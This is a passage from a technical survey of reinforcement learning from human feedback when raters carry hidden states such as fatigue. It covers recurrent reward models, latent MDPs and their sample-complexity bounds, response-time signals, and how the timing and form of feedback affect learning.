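Based on a comparison of guarantees, they advise developers who suspect a recursive structure in the feedback to use model-free methods, such as value functions that take the history as input. Otherwise, they say, a separate model of rewards and transitions is enough. The lock is also an extreme case, like a reader who checks a proof line by line and gives no credit after the first mistake. With fatigue, a badly chosen first answer lowers later rewards but doesn't hide all the information in them, so recursion may help less.

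The history-aware dimension is usually smaller than the older Bellman-eluder dimension because it considers fewer candidates. However, the Bellman-eluder dimension is the lower of two figures, one based on the distributions that policies produce and the other on single histories. When the single-history figure is very low, the Bellman-eluder dimension can be smaller than the history-aware one.

### One network for every time step

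The saving depends on how the developer defines the class of value functions. For the lock, each combination determines all six value functions, so there are a million candidates. If the developer instead trains a separate network for each digit, the networks can encode different combinations. The network for digit h can represent 10^h value functions, so the six networks together can represent 10^21 sets of value functions, nearly all of which don't correspond to any lock.

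Kausik and colleagues therefore advise using one network for all time steps. In a session of 30 answers, 30 separate networks would each have to learn how quickly the rater tires, whereas a shared network can use what it learns from the third answer when it processes the twentieth. Developers who turn a language model into a value function already do this, since the model applies the same weights at every token. Sharing could still hurt if the update rule changed during the session, for instance because a rater tired faster after lunch. Giving the network the time as an input would let it account for such a change.

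### Reward models with a memory

GOLF needs a list of candidates that includes the truth. In practice, developers train a neural network to build the memory itself. The most direct example is a recurrent network, which carries a short list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it with each observation. The list of numbers corresponds to u, and the network's weights correspond to δ. *MATE* (2026) notes that the computation per step stays constant however long the history is, but that training is often unstable. Transformers, the other standard choice, refer back to the history itself.

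Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, applied recurrent networks to the problem of hidden rater states. They assumed that a rater watches a trajectory in order and scores it as

$$G=\sum_{t}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

The hidden state h can be a fact about the environment that the rater notices but the learner's state omits, or something about the rater, such as a mood that earlier events have changed. The only training label for each trajectory was its total score G, so the networks had to learn the reward for each step, the update rule and the starting state from these totals.

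In the first four of the five tasks, an agent moves around a plane for 100 steps, and its visible state is just its position.

| Task | What the visible state leaves out | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | The time | The treasure zone costs 1 per step until step 50 and pays 1 per step afterwards |
| Moving | The time | The treasure zone slides left and right |
| Key | Whether the agent has collected a key | The treasure pays nothing without it |
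| Charger | How long the agent has spent charging | The treasure pays more after a longer charge |
| Lunar Lander | How long the craft has been on the pad | After 50 steps there, it has to take off and hover |

Early and colleagues compared three recurrent designs with an ordinary network that scored each step independently. The best design overall also passed the latest observation straight to the output, so the memory only had to store information from earlier steps. On the Key task, the mean squared error of its predicted scores was 0.39, against 7.76 for the network without memory.

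They then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them access to the learned hidden state. With the best design, these agents performed nearly as well as agents with the true rewards and true hidden states, and they did better on Timer and Lunar Lander. The learned state may have been easier to learn from than the true one. Agents with the true rewards but no hidden state did poorly, which fits the earlier proof that a policy without memory can lose reward permanently.

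The networks also tolerated noisy labels. On almost every measure, Early and colleagues had to swap at least 30 per cent of the labels between trajectories before the best recurrent model did as badly as the memoryless one with clean labels. They swapped the labels at random, though, so the test does not cover raters whose errors all go in the same direction.

The study shows that a recurrent network can recover this kind of hidden variable from scores for whole trajectories. It does not show whether a network can recover a person's mood, because all the labels came from programs that knew the true reward. The tasks were also made easier because Early and colleagues knew that two numbers were enough to describe each hidden state and gave the networks a memory of that size. Nobody knows the right size for a human rater. On the Key task, the learned memory separated agents with and without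 the key, but it also separated them by where they had started, so one could not assume that everything in the memory concerned the key.

*MTRec* (2025) describes a more recent model that comes closer to real users. It is a recommender system that infers a user's inner satisfaction, or "mental reward", from their clicks, assuming that users choose what to click to maximise this reward over time. The reward depends on the interaction history, so the model can represent a changing user, but it does not compress the history into an explicit state with an update rule.

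On book reviews from Amazon, the average predicted satisfaction fell over the first ten steps, and the paper suggests that users may get tired. This is weak evidence of fatigue, because consecutive steps are products that a customer reviewed, possibly months apart, and nobody independently measured how tired the customers were. In a seven-day trial on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, adding the mental reward to training raised average viewing time by about 7 per cent. The signal is therefore useful for keeping people watching, but the trial doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of the rest of the method, and longer viewing doesn't necessarily mean greater satisfaction.

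*RLAF* (2025) uses an explicit compact state but no human raters. Instead, a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them, tracks progress through a task and generates the preferences between trajectories. The paper proves that the learned policy is near-optimal if the preferences are consistent, the reward model is expressive enough and the agent explores sufficiently. The automaton's state is known in advance, whereas a tired rater's state has to be learned.

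### Learning the memory and the policy together

A memory can also be trained directly for reward, without a reward model in between. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner an internal state S_t, which it updates at random according to a rule ν and uses to choose its next action according to a rule φ:

$$S_t\sim\nu(\cdot\mid S_{t-1},A_{t-1},O_t),\qquad A_t\sim\phi(\cdot\mid S_t).$$

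Here O_t is the latest observation, such as a user's message, and A_t is the learner's action. After each session, the algorithm adjusts the parameters θ of both rules in the direction

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}R_{t:H}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\log\nu_\theta(S_t\mid S_{t-1},A_{t-1},O_t)+\log\phi_\theta(A_t\mid S_t)\Big],$$

where R_{t:H} is the reward from step t to the end. Memory updates and actions that come before high rewards become more likely. If remembering that the last two answers were long leads to better choices, the algorithm reinforces that habit without any instruction to track fatigue.

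Earlier methods often trained the memory to predict future observations. This objective is poorly suited to modeling an annotator who works through a fixed queue, because the memory could predict the prompts without tracking fatigue at all. The two methods that Kar and colleagues use for comparison belong to a framework that also takes rewards into account, which would give some reason to track fatigue.

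Kar and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges. Over K episodes, the average squared length of the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the parameters could still improve the policy, is at most of order H^{3.5}/√K, where H is the number of steps in a session. The bound grows polynomially but steeply with H, so keeping it at the same level when a session grows from 10 steps to 200 would take over a billion times as many episodes.

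The result does not bound the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy, because a policy with a small gradient can still be poor. On a six-digit lock that rewards only the full combination, a learner that turns the dials at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. Small changes to its policy barely affect this success rate, so its gradient is close to zero even though it earns almost no reward. Kar and colleagues leave the conditions for reaching the best policy to future work.

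They tested the algorithm on five simulated tasks: two mazes, a pole-balancing problem in which the learner sees only velocities, a medical treatment problem and a machine that needs repairs. The last two most resemble a rater who is getting tired, because toxicity builds up unseen in the patient and wear in the machine, and the learner has to decide when to ease off. Each method trained for a million steps with ten random seeds. The new algorithm had the highest median score on all five tasks when each run was scored at its best checkpoint. This scoring favours methods whose performance fluctuates, as this one's did, but the new algorithm was also ahead on the average learning curves. The paper uses a chatbot and its user as an illustration but includes no experiment with human feedback.

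These memories start every session in the same state. In the model that Early and colleagues use, the hidden state then changes only with the observed states and actions, so the model produces the same estimate for two raters who watch the same trajectory, even if one arrived exhausted. In Kar and colleagues' method, the learner's state can also change with what a user writes, but this helps only if the user's messages show signs of exhaustion.

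## When the interaction does not reveal the rater's state

Suppose half the readers in the fatigue example arrive fresh, at u = 0, and the other half at u = 2 after a long day. The assistant has not yet given an answer, so the history is the same for both groups. No decoder can compute u from it, and the guarantees for POR-UCRL, which assume that the history determines u, do not apply.

The best plan now depends on who has arrived:

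| Four answers | Fresh reader | Tired reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, short, long, long | 3.17 | 1.17 | 2.17 |
| Short, long, short, long | 3.00 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Short, short, long, long | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

An assistant that knew the starting level would use the first plan for fresh readers and the last for tired ones, and would earn 2.92 on average. Without that knowledge, it can earn at most 2.67.

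Feedback during the session doesn't make up for not knowing the reader's state at the start. A fresh reader always gives a long first answer a thumbs-up, and a tired reader does so one time in three. A thumbs-down therefore proves that the reader is tired, and a thumbs-up raises the probability that the reader is fresh from 1/2 to 3/4. But a long answer also tires a tired reader further, so the best policy that starts with one earns only 2.5, less than the best policy that doesn't. A truthful reply to "How tired are you?" before the session would be worth 0.25 per session.

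The example is also an easy case, because two short answers bring both readers to u = 0 and erase the difference between them. Two short answers would not erase a bad mood that lasts all session.

### Why averaging distorts yes-or-no labels

When a logistic function converts rewards into probabilities of approval, the average label does not measure the average reward. If an answer is worth 0 to half the raters and 4 to the other half, they approve of it with probabilities 0.50 and 0.98, or 0.74 on average. An answer worth 2 to everyone would have the same average reward but an approval rate of 0.88.

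The difference can reverse a ranking. An answer worth 1.5 to everyone has an approval rate of 0.82, so a learner that fits one reward per answer will rank it above the answer worth 2 on average. More labels only make the learner more confident in this incorrect ranking. Pooling comparisons from raters in different states causes a similar distortion.

Some of the lost information can be recovered from the correlation between labels in the same session. If the rater's state lasts through a session, two answers of this kind will both be approved 61 per cent of the time. If all raters valued such answers equally and the approval rate were still 74 per cent, both would be approved 55 per cent of the time. A learner that tracks which labels came from the same session can therefore detect that there are two kinds of rater.

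### Latent decision processes

The natural model for this situation is the latent Markov decision process, or latent MDP. At the start of each episode, one of M contexts is drawn at random. The context fixes the probabilities of next states and rewards for the whole episode, and the learner never finds out which context was drawn. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) gave the first results on how many episodes learning takes in this model.

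For a rater, the context is whatever they bring to the session, such as a starting level of fatigue or a tendency to tire quickly. The fatigue example fits the model if the observed state records the fatigue level that each type of reader would have reached after the answers so far. This pair of levels is (0, 2) at the start and (1, 3) after one long answer. There are at most nine such pairs, however long the session lasts. A learner that did not know the rule for updating the levels would also have to learn it.

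If the learner knew the rules of every context, it could keep a belief b_t(m), the probability that the current context is m, and update it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(m)=\frac{b_t(m)\,T_m(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_m(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{k}b_t(k)\,T_k(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_k(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

T_m gives the probability of the next state in context m, and R_m gives the probability of the reward. The change from 1/2 to 3/4 after a thumbs-up is one such update.

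### Raters who cancel each other out

In practice the learner has to discover the rules of each context, and Kwon and colleagues prove that this can take a number of episodes exponential in M. A simple case of their construction has three equally common types of rater and sessions of three answers. The assistant picks each answer from A styles. At each step one style is right, but the assistant isn't told which.

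| Rater | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Leaves if it is wrong | Leaves if it is wrong | Approves if it is right |
| Type 2 | Stays | Leaves if it is right | Never approves |
| Type 3 | Leaves if it is right | Leaves if it is wrong | Never approves |

After the first answer, only type 3 raters leave if it was right, and only type 1 raters leave if it was wrong. Exactly one of the two remaining types leaves after the second answer. The assistant therefore always loses a third of its raters at the first step and half of the rest at the second, and it learns nothing from these departures. Type 1 raters approve, but they remain only if all three answers are right.

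If all raters were type 1, the assistant could find each right style in at most A attempts, because these raters stay only if the answer was right. In the mixture, other raters leave because the answer was right, so a rater's leaving doesn't reveal whether the answer was wrong.

With M types and M steps, there are A^M sequences, and a wrong one rules out only itself. If the final approval is a coin flip, slightly biased in type 1's favour when the answer is right, the search takes on the order of A^M/ε² episodes. Adding intermediate states that act as a larger menu of actions raises this to

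$$\Big(\frac{SA}{M}\Big)^{M}\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{2}}.$$

*Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) restates the bound as A^{M−1} episodes for A actions and M contexts, or about 260,000 episodes for four actions and ten contexts. Like the combination lock, this is a worst case, and real raters are unlikely to cancel each other out so exactly.

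### When there are only a few contexts

The bound grows exponentially with the number of contexts, M, but not with the length of the session. If raters arrive either fresh or tired and nothing else about them matters, M is 2. Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* that when M is small, learning is polynomial in the other quantities, with no further assumptions about the contexts.

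Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data and looks for a memoryless policy for which two of these models make different predictions. It then combines that policy with earlier ones, switching between them at up to 2M − 1 points in the session and sometimes acting at random at those points. That many points are enough because the joint statistics of at most 2M − 1 steps can be used to tell the models apart. With two contexts (M = 2), this means at most three steps, however long the session.

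Leaving out logarithms and a factor for the size of the model class, the number of episodes is

$$\big(M^{4}S^{6}A^{4}H^{7}\big)^{2M-1}\,\frac{M^{4}H^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}.$$

For 2 contexts, 5 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this quantity exceeds 10^47, although the problem has only about 10^13 histories. The theorem establishes how the quantity grows in long sessions, but it is not useful for a session of ten answers.

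Matters improve if the answers don't change what happens next. Consider an annotator whose mood is fixed for the session and who neither tires nor leaves. This is a latent bandit, and Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs*, show that the number of episodes is then at most of order

$$\mathrm{poly}(A)+\mathrm{poly}(M,H)^{\min(M,H)}.$$

The number of actions is no longer raised to a power. The three-rater construction depended on reaching the last step with the right rater still present, whereas in a bandit every action is available at any time. The algorithm also uses the fact that there are few moods. With two moods and 100 answer styles, each mood has a list of 100 approval rates. Both lists lie in the same plane, so measurements on a few well-chosen styles determine the rest.

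### Asking the rater afterwards

Another way out is to reveal the context once the episode is over. For a rater, this means asking at the end of the session how tired they were when they began. The answer comes too late to help in that session, but the learner can file the session's data under the right context. In their 2021 paper, Kwon and colleagues adapt UCRL, the older optimistic method on which POR-UCRL also builds, to this case. The algorithm keeps separate counts for each context and, when planning, adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried in that context. Over K episodes its regret is at most of order

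$$HS\sqrt{MA\,HK}.$$

The number of contexts now appears only under a square root, so distinguishing four moods instead of one doubles the bound.

Asking raters about their state before the session would be even better, because the problem would split into M ordinary ones, one for each state. But a developer can question paid annotators during training and then deploy an assistant that doesn't need to question its users, as long as the mix of states is the same among users as among annotators.

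The wording of the question matters. After two short answers, both readers in the fatigue example are at u = 0, so both would give the same reply to "How tired are you now?" The theorem also assumes that the reply is always correct, but a rater who is exhausted at the end may misremember how the session began. The learner would then assign the data to the wrong context.

The paper's simulations used 7 contexts, 15 states and sessions of 30 steps. The algorithm converged to the best policy when the contexts were revealed, but settled on a worse one when it had to infer them, starting from a random guess about the rules. Inferring the contexts worked as well as having them revealed only when the initial guess was already good.

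### Telling raters apart within a session

The learner can also do without asking when its observations differ enough between contexts. A latent MDP is δ-separated if, for every state and action, the probabilities of the learner's next observation differ by at least δ between any two contexts. An approval rate of 0.9 for fresh raters and 0.4 for tired ones gives δ = 0.5.

After W steps, the learner can pick the context under which the session so far was most probable. Chen and colleagues show that, if the learner knows the rules of each context, the chance of picking the wrong one is at most

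$$M\,e^{-\delta^{2}(W-1)/2}.$$

With two contexts, this bound falls below 5 per cent after 31 steps if δ = 0.5 and after 739 steps if δ = 0.1. An annotator who labels a thousand pairs in a forty-hour week would take about an hour and a quarter to complete 31 steps and about thirty working hours to complete 739, which is longer than most moods last.

Sessions have to be long enough for this identification to work. The 2021 paper needed a horizon that grew like 1/δ⁴, together with a good initial model or further assumptions for finding one. Chen and colleagues reduce the sufficient horizon to about

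$$H\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\log\big(MS/(\varepsilon\delta)\big)}{\delta^{2}},$$

with no initial model, and the number of episodes is then of order M²S⁴A²H⁴/ε². They also prove that no algorithm can be polynomial in general unless H is at least of order log(M/ε)/δ². They do this by attaching a faint signal to each context of a hard latent MDP. The contexts are then formally separated, but a short session ends before the signal adds up to anything.

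For latent bandits, the 2022 paper assumes only that every pair of contexts differs by γ on at least one action. A horizon of about M²/γ² is then enough, where M is the number of contexts. Older methods that sort sessions into clusters needed about A/γ², where A is the number of actions. With two moods as the contexts, 100 answer styles as the actions and γ = 0.5, the required horizon falls from 400 answers to 16, ignoring constants and logarithms.

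The fatigue example fails the stricter test. A short answer earns 1/2 from everyone, so giving only short answers reveals nothing about the reader. Chen and colleagues also have a result for contexts that can be distinguished only under the best policy, but it requires the developer to know in advance another policy that exposes the differences. For raters, such a policy might occasionally give a long answer as a probe, though the four-answer session showed that a probe can lose more reward than the resulting information helps to regain.

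### Why results on partial observation do not settle the matter

A latent MDP is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which the hidden part never changes. Kausik and colleagues give three reasons why the large literature on learning in POMDPs doesn't cover raters with hidden states.

As in the model discussed earlier, the rater's state need not be Markovian. A rater might resent the second answer, show no sign of it for several answers, and then hold it against the ninth.

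Even if the state is Markovian, there may be more hidden states than observations. Most positive results assume that the learner can recover the probabilities of the hidden states from those of its observations. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down has too few outcomes for that. If half the readers are at u = 0 and half at u = 2, a long answer wins approval two-thirds of the time, the same as if everyone were at u = 1. Observations from several steps may separate the two cases, but standard algorithms require a list, in advance, of short tests that would do so. Kwon and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that a latent MDP does not come with such a list.

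The last difficulty is that the reward is hidden. Kausik and colleagues found only one paper with guarantees for problems that have more hidden states than observations, and that paper assumes the reward is visible and depends only on observed states.

This last gap also affects the latent MDP results, which treat the reward as known or visible. A developer who applies them with a thumbs-up as the reward will get a system that maximises approval. But identifying the context gives the learner a separate approval rate for each context. If the learner also knows the curve that relates rewards to labels, it can convert each rate into a reward before averaging, which removes the distortion from averaging the rates. In the earlier example, 0.50 becomes 0, 0.98 becomes 4, and the average is 2, the correct value.

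### Computing time after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A learner that knows all the contexts still has to compute a good policy. Chen and colleagues give a simple method for separated contexts. The learner plans for every possible history in the first W steps, then guesses the context and plays the best policy for it. This takes time of order (SA)^W times a polynomial, where W is about 2 log(M/ε)/δ².

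They also prove that no algorithm can do much better, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time exponential in the number of yes-or-no variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The proof-checking software Lean verified the proof, and other researchers posted simpler ones within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The bound on planning time is therefore no longer supported.

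Refuting ETH does not make planning fast, because a faster algorithm for 3-SAT is not an algorithm for latent MDPs. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Chen and colleagues also showed that a polynomial-time planner for separated latent MDPs would imply P = NP, which remains an open question. The refutation does not affect that result. It also does not affect the bounds on episodes and session length, because they are information-theoretic.

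### Signals beyond the label

Any further signal that differs between a fresh and a tired rater increases δ. The horizon needed falls with the square of δ, so doubling δ cuts it to about a quarter. Even an unreliable self-report can be such a signal. If two states are equally likely and reports are right 80 per cent of the time, one report raises the learner's belief in the reported state from 50 to 80 per cent. Asking again helps little if the rater misjudges their own state the same way each time.

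Recording response times requires no extra effort from the rater. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses them to recover the average preference of a mixed group. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person comparing two answers accumulates noisy evidence. The evidence drifts at a rate v, the difference in value between the answers, until it reaches b or −b and the person chooses. The probability of choosing the first answer is σ(2bv), so the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model. The learner can also use the response times to infer how strong a preference was, since strong preferences tend to produce quick choices.

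The paper derives a weight w_b(t) for each response time t. If z is +1 or −1 depending on the choice, the average of z·w_b(t) is an unbiased estimate of the average of v for any mixture of raters. This removes the distortion from averaging even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. The method can also estimate b from the response times if all raters share the same b.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The estimate from choices alone levelled off about 6.5 degrees from the direction of the participants' average preference, while adding response times brought it within about 3.6 degrees. The improvement is real, but the error was already small and the task is far simpler than judging prose.

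The shared b, which stands for caution, is the weak point for hidden states. A tired rater may well become less careful, and the paper lists caution that varies between people or over time as a limitation. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) uses the ratio of the average choice to the average response time. In the drift-diffusion model this ratio is v/b, so a rater whose caution halves appears to have preferences twice as strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a training objective that keeps small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned rewards, but a halving of caution would be a large error.

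*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less, treating response times as noisy and comparable only within a group, such as one annotator or one labelling session. Within each group, it ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger differences for the faster ones. In simulations where each group had its own speed, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using only 61 to 83 per cent as much data. Grouping by session corrects for a rater who is slow all day, but not for one who slows down during the session. It also discards the comparison between sessions, which would show a lasting state. The method makes the reward model less sensitive to the rater's state without estimating that state.

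Other behaviour can serve as evidence too. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to infer what a person wants or believes from their actions. At each step, the model lists several hypotheses with probabilities, much like the belief in a latent MDP. Training rewards hypotheses that make the person's observed actions likely, so nobody has to label the person's true mental state. It also adds a bonus for keeping several hypotheses open. In simulated grid worlds and households, the trained models inferred goals faster and more accurately than methods that search through hypotheses at the time of use. In a study with human users, they also gave effective help in real time.

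These tests concerned goals, such as which two blocks a person wanted to join, and a planner or a language model could estimate which actions each goal would lead to. No comparable planner exists for fatigue, so a developer would first need a model of how tired raters behave. To check that model, the developer would need sessions in which someone had measured the raters' fatigue.

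## How the timing and form of feedback change the result

A developer can choose when raters give feedback and whether they score outputs or compare them, even without measuring the raters' fatigue. On the combination lock, timing makes an exponential difference, because without a click after each correct digit the learner has to search whole combinations. But giving a verdict after every answer is more work for raters and may tire them, so it matters whether other tasks benefit as much from frequent feedback as the lock does.

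### When one verdict at the end is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, start with a fixed dataset of sessions, each labelled only with its total reward R. They look for a reward function for single steps whose sums match the totals:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2.$$

The developer fits this function on half the sessions and uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half. The developer can then use any algorithm that expects step-by-step rewards.

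The result depends on how well the data cover the behaviour of interest. Let d_h(s, a) be the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step h. The coverage coefficient compares this probability under a policy π with its value under the policy that collected the data:

$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mathrm{data}}(s,a)}.$$

With n sessions, totals between 0 and 1, and N candidate reward functions, the filled-in rewards misjudge the value of π by at most about

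$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\log N}{n}}.$$

The data need to cover only single steps, not whole sequences of actions. Suppose the data come from choosing among 4 actions at random for 10 steps, with one observed state throughout. A policy that fixes one action for each step takes that action 4 times as often as it appears in the data, so the coverage coefficient is 4. The policy produces its whole sequence 4^10 (about a million) times as often as the data contain it. Earlier bounds for learning from preferences mostly depended on the ratio for whole sequences.

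Surprisingly, the first ratio is enough even though errors can cancel. A reward function that is a point too high at step 3 and a point too low at step 7 still gets the total right. The proof handles this with the Markov property, under which the past and future are independent given the current state. If the errors before some state varied a lot, the errors after it could not reliably offset them, and the totals would be wrong. States with such variable errors must therefore be rare in the data, and good coverage makes them rare under the new policy too.

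Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out what the single verdict costs. Their algorithm fits step rewards and values together, and evaluates each policy pessimistically where the data leave room for doubt. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^4\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

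sessions, where C_sa now concerns only the best policy. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor H⁴. The corresponding lower bound for step-by-step rewards is H³/ε², so the price is one extra factor of H, or ten times as many sessions when each has ten steps. In the same units, the bound from Jia and colleagues grows like H⁵.

The example behind the lower bound has one state per step, two actions and no randomness in what happens next, so the extra factor comes only from compressing H rewards into one label. Under these bounds, raters would give about the same number of labels either way, because a step-by-step session takes H labels. But with one label per session, they would have to read H times as many answers.

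### Learning from verdicts while exploring

Both results assume that somebody has already collected suitable data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has to collect its own. They replace coverage with coverability, the lowest coverage coefficient that any single dataset could achieve against all the policies under consideration. It is a property of the environment, and the learner doesn't need to have such a dataset. With coverability C_cov and function classes described by about d parameters, the learner needs on the order of

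$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes when totals lie between 0 and 1. This is about H times the figure for GOLF with step-by-step rewards.

Their algorithm chooses a value function and a set of step rewards together, favouring combinations that predict a high total and fit the data. It then runs H episodes, following the resulting policy up to a different step in each and a fixed reference policy after that. Because the switch point varies, the totals help show which steps earned the reward.

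The reward model and the policy used to explore need to be chosen together. Chen and colleagues show that a learner which first fits a reward model and then explores with it can get stuck, in the worst case permanently, because a wrong model may lead it away from the data that would correct the model. Standard RLHF fits the reward model first. The result from Jia and colleagues supports that order when the dataset already has good coverage, but not when the system has to discover better behaviour for itself.

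Chen and colleagues also give a negative result, using a problem with only two steps, known transitions and rewards described by d parameters. About d²/ε² episodes are enough when the learner sees a reward after each step, but the number needed grows exponentially in d when it sees only the total. The problem must break one of the positive theorem's conditions, most likely coverability, because otherwise the two results would contradict each other. The step rewards have a low eluder dimension, which makes them easy to learn one step at a time. Guarantees that rely on such structure, including those for GOLF, can therefore fail when feedback arrives only at the end.

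### Why the lock does not contradict these results

The results differ in who collects the data, what the data cover and how the final verdict depends on the steps:

| Result | Data | Coverage | Final verdict | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock without clicks, Kausik and colleagues | Learner explores | Not assumed | All or nothing | Exponential in H |
| Jia and colleagues | Fixed dataset | All policies considered | Sum of step rewards | Polynomial in H |
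| Ren and Xie, first result | Fixed dataset | Best policy | Sum of step rewards | Polynomial in H |
| Ren and Xie, second result | Fixed dataset | Best policy | All or nothing | Exponential in H |
| Chen and colleagues, first result | Learner explores | Low coverability | Sum of step rewards | Polynomial in H |
| Chen and colleagues, second result | Learner explores | Not assumed | Sum of step rewards | Exponential in d |

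A dataset might consist of random attempts on the six-digit lock, with ten options for each digit. The learner observes a single unchanging state, so the coverage coefficient is 10. But whether the last digit earns a reward depends on the first five, so the total reward is not a sum of Markovian step rewards. The developer can make it one by adding to the state whether every digit so far is correct. On average, one random attempt in 100,000 then reaches the last digit with the first five correct, and the coverage coefficient rises to a million. Neither description satisfies both the assumption of Markovian rewards and the assumption of good coverage. An exploring learner that could see the added part of the state would do well, but seeing it is equivalent to hearing the clicks.

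Ren and Xie's second result shows that good coverage alone is not enough. It concerns a verdict of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, which is the product of the step rewards. Even with a coverage coefficient of at most 2 and no randomness in the transitions, the expected loss after n sessions can be at least

$$\frac14\Big(1-\frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\Big).$$

If a rater rejects a whole session over one mistake, getting the loss below 1/8 in sessions of 30 steps takes about 268 million sessions. Ren and Xie also identify combining rules between a sum and a product for which learning remains polynomial, but the learner has to know the rule in advance.

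A rater's hidden state creates the same difficulty as the lock, though often in a milder form. In the fatigue example, a long answer is worth from 0 to 1 depending on what came before, so the total is not a sum of rewards for observed states and actions. Adding the fatigue level to the state fixes this. If a coin flip determines whether each answer in the data is long or short, every fatigue level keeps occurring, and the coverage coefficient never exceeds 16. If the state is the whole history instead, the coefficient for a session of 30 answers is about a billion.

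One verdict per session could therefore be enough for this kind of fatigue, if the developer knows how answers affect it. The theorem also applies only if the rater adds up what each answer was worth to them when they read it. A rater who is exhausted by the end may instead mark down the whole session, including the answers they enjoyed at the time.

Language models are a harder case. Jia and colleagues point out that when each token is an action, the state contains all the text so far, so single-step coverage becomes coverage of whole trajectories. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that dependence on whole-trajectory coverage can be unavoidable when only finished texts receive a reward. In its example, the coverage coefficient for whole sequences is C, and an algorithm that checks at most C/40 outputs has at most a one-in-four chance of seeing a rewarded one.

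### Between one verdict and a verdict at every step

A rater can also judge a session in parts. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* divides each episode into m equal segments. If the rater gives each segment a yes or a no, the regret bounds contain the factor

$$\exp\Big(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\Big),$$

where r_max is the largest reward for a step. With ten steps and r_max = 1, this is about 148 for one verdict, 12 for two and 2.7 for five. If the rater instead reports the total reward for each segment, the number of segments hardly matters.

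The difference arises because the logistic curve is flat at both ends. A very good session and a fairly good one both get a yes nearly every time, so the label does not distinguish them. Shorter segments have smaller totals, which lie on the steeper part of the curve. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lets the algorithm choose where to divide an episode after seeing it, so the segments can differ in length.

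That paper also changes what the learner maximises. Chatterji and colleagues maximised the probability of a yes. This probability is a curved function of the total reward, so the best policy may need a memory even when every step reward is Markovian. The newer method uses the yes-or-no answers to estimate the step rewards and then maximises their sum, for which a Markovian policy is enough. Like the other results for sums, this one does not account for a rater's mood carrying over from one segment to the next.

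Graded verdicts carry more information than a yes or a no. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, have the rater give each finished episode a grade from 0 to K − 1. The probability of grade i is

$$P(y=i\mid\tau)=\frac{\exp\big(w_i\cdot\phi(\tau)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\exp\big(w_j\cdot\phi(\tau)\big)},$$

where φ(τ) lists known features of the whole trajectory, as in the yes-or-no model of Chatterji and colleagues, and each grade has its own unknown weights w_i. The learner maximises the expected grade, which does not have to be a sum of step rewards.

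Elahi and colleagues prove that regret grows like √N over N episodes if the learner knows the transitions. The bound contains the factor e^{8B}, where B limits the size of the weights, and this factor is about 3,000 for B = 1 and 9 million for B = 2. The bound also assumes that the data determine all the weights. This is impossible as written, because adding the same vector to every grade's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged. Setting one grade's weights to zero would remove that ambiguity, but the episodes would still have to vary enough to determine the other weights. The algorithm does little to ensure this, since it adds the same uncertainty bonus to every trajectory, up to the top grade. The experiments were simulations in grid worlds and searched only Markovian policies.

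If the system can restart from the middle of a session, a developer can construct step rewards from final verdicts. The system finishes the session several times from the same point, and the average verdict shows how good that point was. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantage as the step reward, meaning how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state, leads to the same best policy as the true rewards. Using the value itself can lead to a worse one. With a human rater, a true restart would have to restore the rater's state as well as the text, but someone who has just read three answers cannot return to their earlier state.

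### From ratings to comparisons

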